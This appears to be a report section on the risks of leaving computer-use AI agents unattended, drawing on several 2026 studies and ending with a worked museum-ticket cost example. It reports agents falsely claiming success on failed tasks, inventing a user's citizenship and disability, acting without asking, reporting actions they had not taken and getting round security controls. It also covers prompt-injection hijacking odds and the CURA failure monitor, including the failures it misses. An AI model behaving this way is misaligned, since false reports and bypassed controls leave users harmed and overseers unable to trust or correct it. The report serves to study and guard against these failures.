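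METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where software could check the answer but were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

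In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply. The 80% horizon (the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time) for OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends would predict. Real work is a harder test because its instructions are less complete, as are most requests to a browser agent.

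### Failures that end in a success claim

The agent in the study by Kumar and colleagues had no human supervisor. It used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus model to check whether each task was possible, plan it and then carry it out in up to 100 steps. Its average score was 82.9, above the benchmark's human reference of 72.4. It fully completed 290 of the 361 tasks and failed the other 71. Few of the failures were near misses, because the scores imply that they earned only about 13% partial credit on average.

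The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures (90%). In six others it ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it. It had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. In 61 of the 64 false claims, its final message mentioned no obstacle.

In some of these runs, the agent noticed the difficulty while working. During one failed task it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

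The agent failed 19.7% of these tasks overall, and 19.3% of the 331 runs that ended with a success claim. A user who came back to find "done" on the screen would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the task was done.

These results come from one agent on one benchmark, and another product may report its failures more reliably. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller open-source agent, had the same problem. It fully completed 32.1% of the tasks, and only 44.9% of its completion claims were true.

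### An alarm for runs in trouble

CURA, the system after which Kumar and colleagues named their paper, is a program that tries to detect failure without relying on the agent's report. At each step it looks at six things: how often the agent has recently written about changing course, how unusual the step's timing and length are, whether the next screenshot is surprising, how much text the agent produces, how varied its screens are, and whether it is seeing anything new. CURA combines these into a suspicion score $S_t$ and keeps a running total:

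$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

Subtracting 0.5 from each score lets the total fall during normal work, though never below zero. If five steps score 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, −0.3 and 2.0, the totals after each step are 0, 0.4, 1.4, 0.6 and 2.1. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 at its main setting. A steady score of 2 would take 12 steps to reach it, so one odd step isn't enough.

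The false-alarm rate is the share of *successful* runs that trigger the alarm. To choose the threshold, Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs and a statistical test designed to keep this rate below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. They report three settings:

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs that triggered it | Failures caught | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
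| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. That could leave time for a person to step in, or for software to pause the run until someone arrives. The alarm also went off in about 19 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers repeatedly tested it on successful runs they had not used to set it up, the false-alarm rate was 5.6% on average and the detection rate was 41%.

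The 6.6% false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that triggered an alarm. Of the about 49 alarms here, 19 were false, or 39%. For an agent that failed only 2% of its tasks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 8 real alarms and 65 false ones in 1,000 runs. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be false, which would give users good reason to ignore them.

The alarm is weakest on the failures that matter most for a browser agent. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks. Failed runs in browser and document tasks tended to end quickly, with little repetition and a confident report. A run that ends after eight steps would need an average score above 2.6 to trigger the alarm.

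It also can't detect a mistaken belief. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, and the run looked normal throughout. A run would look just as normal if the agent mistakenly counted 12:15 as morning.

Much of the alarm's success comes from detecting runs that have gone on too long. With a 10% limit on false alarms, counting steps alone caught 34% of failures, so a user without CURA could get part of the benefit from a step or time limit. However, stopping flagged runs automatically also ends some that would have succeeded. At a similar setting, stopping every flagged run would have lowered the full-completion rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Passing flagged runs to a person or a stronger model avoids this loss, if one is available.

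### Vague instructions

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark that tests whether agents stop when carrying out an instruction literally would be a mistake. Of its 90 desktop tasks, 30 depend on context that the instruction doesn't mention, 30 are ambiguous, and 30 are contradictory or impossible.

In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied the files in a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. In another, an international student asked for help minimising the tax they owed, and the agent invented a citizenship and a disability for them.

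The researchers tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Another model judged whether each agent meant to take the undesired action and whether it succeeded:

| Type of task | Tried to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
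| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The gap between the two columns is more informative. The weakest models looked safest because they usually couldn't complete the undesired goals they pursued. Llama-3.2-11B pursued the undesired goal in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Agents have since become much better at finishing tasks, which makes this kind of mistake more dangerous unless their judgment has also improved.

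Telling the agents to pause and reflect before acting lowered the first rate from 80.8% to 61.4%. A user can remove some of the ambiguity more reliably by naming the script or giving a latest acceptable time for the museum.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also exceed a clear instruction. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a model to find posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way that its user didn't expect. This produced 6,623 reported failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. Several bear directly on unattended runs:

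| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Got round a security control | 1.3% |

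The most common complaint is about wasted time and money. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A person watching the screen or a spending limit would have ended that run within minutes.

The percentages measure what people post about, mostly in coding communities, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short descriptions of failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The serious, hard-to-notice failures included getting round security controls, acting without asking and misreporting actions.

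Participants rated written scenarios, so this doesn't show that they would miss these failures in practice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. But people can't report failures they never noticed, so the real gap may be larger than the survey suggests.

Users have reason to check the log of an unattended run without waiting for complaints or error messages. The visible problems, such as flattery or unnecessary questions, are mostly harmless. If an agent switches off a security setting to get past an obstacle, the change may not be visible in the result, and the user would have to look for it in the log.

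### Pages that other people can write

An unattended agent may meet a prompt injection in any page, email or file it reads. Published rates usually measure how often a single attempt succeeds. If that rate is $a$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

In the outside test that Anthropic commissioned, 0.09% of hijacking attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off. At that rate, a user whose agent met ten hostile pages would have about a 0.9% chance of being hijacked, while an attacker whose planted review reached 1,000 agents would have a 59% chance of hijacking at least one. A rate that is tolerable for a user can therefore still make the attack worthwhile. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, since an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

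The risk therefore depends on how many of the pages the agent reads can be edited by strangers. An agent reading hotel reviews or an inbox sees many more such pages than one copying figures between two of the user's own spreadsheets. A user can reduce this exposure by naming the sites the agent may visit.

Content can also cause harm without containing any instruction to the agent. In one BLIND-ACT task, the user asks the agent to copy a file's text into a comment on somebody's post. The file contains a death threat, and agents posted it. A person watching would probably have read the comment and stopped the run.

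A supervisor wouldn't always prevent harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine update from a software maker's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed the update with a stolen certificate. Each step looks safe, and most people would have installed the update too.

### What the agent's accounts allow

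An agent that works in the user's own browser may have access to every account the user is logged in to. The same click on "Confirm" might do nothing in an empty browser but spend €38 in one with a saved card. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a typed command or a direct connection to a service can be easier to audit than a series of clicks, but it often gives the agent more power over files and networks, so each mistake can do more damage.

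Broad access makes the other conditions worse because it increases what an agent can delete if it misunderstands a request, or leak if it is hijacked. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues was surprised when an agent replied with real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. Such leaks seem to be uncommon, since only one of the 14 people who rated this failure had experienced it, but participants considered them among the most serious failures.

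Participants' most common remedy for failures was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term suggestions. This is easy, but ignoring an explicit instruction was also the second most common failure in the Reddit posts. Removing access works even when the agent ignores instructions, so for an unattended run, a separate browser profile without saved cards or email is better protection than telling the agent not to use them. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions than those who had experienced one, perhaps because restrictions are inconvenient in practice.

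### Damage that can't be undone

Somebody can correct a wrong spreadsheet entry later, but a bank transfer, a sent email or a deleted file without a backup may be permanent. Li and colleagues studied cases in between, where damage has occurred but somebody can still limit it. Their benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks that start after something has gone wrong and allow either 15 or 50 steps to deal with it.

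In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery involves deleting the message, checking who can still open the file, sharing it in the right place and telling the people affected. Even then, anyone who has already read a colleague's salary will still know it.

Li and colleagues compared an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with two versions of the same agent that each drafted ten recovery plans and chose one. Human judges picked the better recovery from each pair. A statistical model fitted to their choices estimated that people would prefer the best version to the plain agent 67% of the time. This shows that choosing among plans helps. It doesn't show how often any of the agents repaired the damage, because the judges only compared recoveries with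 one another.

In a separate part of the study, people rated written recovery plans. They tended to prefer quick, targeted repairs to thorough ones, but often disagreed about particular cases (kappa was only 0.15). One manager might want the whole company told about the leaked salaries, while another would prefer a quiet deletion. An unattended agent has to guess which repair its user would choose, and the repair may involve sending another message that can't be undone.

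BackBench also leaves out the hardest part of an unattended failure, which is noticing the harm, because its agent starts out knowing what it has done. The agent in the CURA study would usually have reported success. Deleting a shared file works best in the first minutes, before many people have opened it, so a mistake that was reversible at first may no longer be if nobody discovers it until the next morning.

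### How much a supervisor would have caught

The added risk of leaving an agent unattended comes from the failures a supervisor would have caught. If the agent fails with probability $q$ and a supervisor would catch a share $w$ of the failures, the added risk is $q \times w$. In the example at the start of this report, the supervisor catches only a quarter of errors, so 15 out of 20 go uncorrected even with supervision. Leaving the agent unattended therefore adds 5 uncorrected errors, compared with the 20 it would add if the supervisor were perfect.

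In experiments, people caught only about half of the wrong answers when reviewing finished runs, and Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than its testers did. An unattended run with good automatic checks may therefore be safer than a supervised run without them. One Reddit user also complained that closely supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone, in which case delegating saves no time.

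Agents also complete a lot of work alone. The agent in the CURA study fully completed four tasks in five on an isolated computer, where a mistake could do no lasting harm. Before starting, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. However, these were benchmark tasks with clear goals, and the agent's owner would still have had to find the 71 failures.

A person can find many of the failures without checking every run. Kumar and colleagues gave each finished run a risk score, and the fifth with the highest scores, about 72 runs, contained 52% of the failures. Reviewing only those logs would be reasonable for reversible work, since the user could redo the bad runs the next day. It would be a poor policy for payments, because the review would miss nearly half of the failures and catch many of the others too late.

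### A research task and a payment task

Suppose a teacher planning a school trip gives an agent two jobs. One is to list the opening hours and group prices of 12 museums. The other is to buy €600 of non-refundable tickets for the chosen museum.

| Condition | Listing the museums | Buying the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 60 steps, but an error on one museum needn't affect the others | About 20 steps, and an early error can spoil the booking |
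| Instructions | Clear, apart from what counts as a group | The date, number of pupils and latest time must all be right |
| Untrusted content | Twelve websites, perhaps with visitor reviews | One website |
| Account access | None needed | Payment card and email |
| Sign of failure | A wrong price looks like a right one | A wrong date looks like a right one |
| Undoing an error | Correct the list | Perhaps impossible |

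The research task is longer and exposes the agent to more text written by strangers, but an agent without logins can't do much damage. One mistake in the payment task could cost €600, even though the task is short.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent fails at either task 10% of the time, and the teacher notices half of the failures, whether by watching throughout or by reading a prompt just before payment. The teacher values their time at €24 an hour, so ten minutes of watching costs €4 and 30 seconds on the prompt costs €0.20. Redoing a bad list would take 20 minutes, or €8.

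| What the teacher does | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the research task | 0.1 × 0.5 × €8 = €0.40 | €4 |
| Watches the payment task | 0.1 × 0.5 × €600 = €30 | €4 |
| Only reads the prompt before payment | 0.1 × 0.5 × €600 = €30 | €0.20 |

The teacher should let the agent do the research task unattended, then check the chosen museum's price before relying on it. An unnoticed mistake about a museum the teacher never considers does no harm. The agent can also work unattended on the payment task, as long as it stops for approval before the last step.

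The prompt is worth reading even if the teacher is inattentive. A teacher who noticed only 13.6% of failures, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, would still save about €8 on average for 20 cents' worth of time. If a better agent failed only 1% of the time, watching the whole payment task would save €3 and cost €4, so the teacher could reasonably stop watching. Reading the prompt would still save €3 for 20 cents' worth of time, and it would remain worthwhile until the failure rate fell below about one booking in 1,500.
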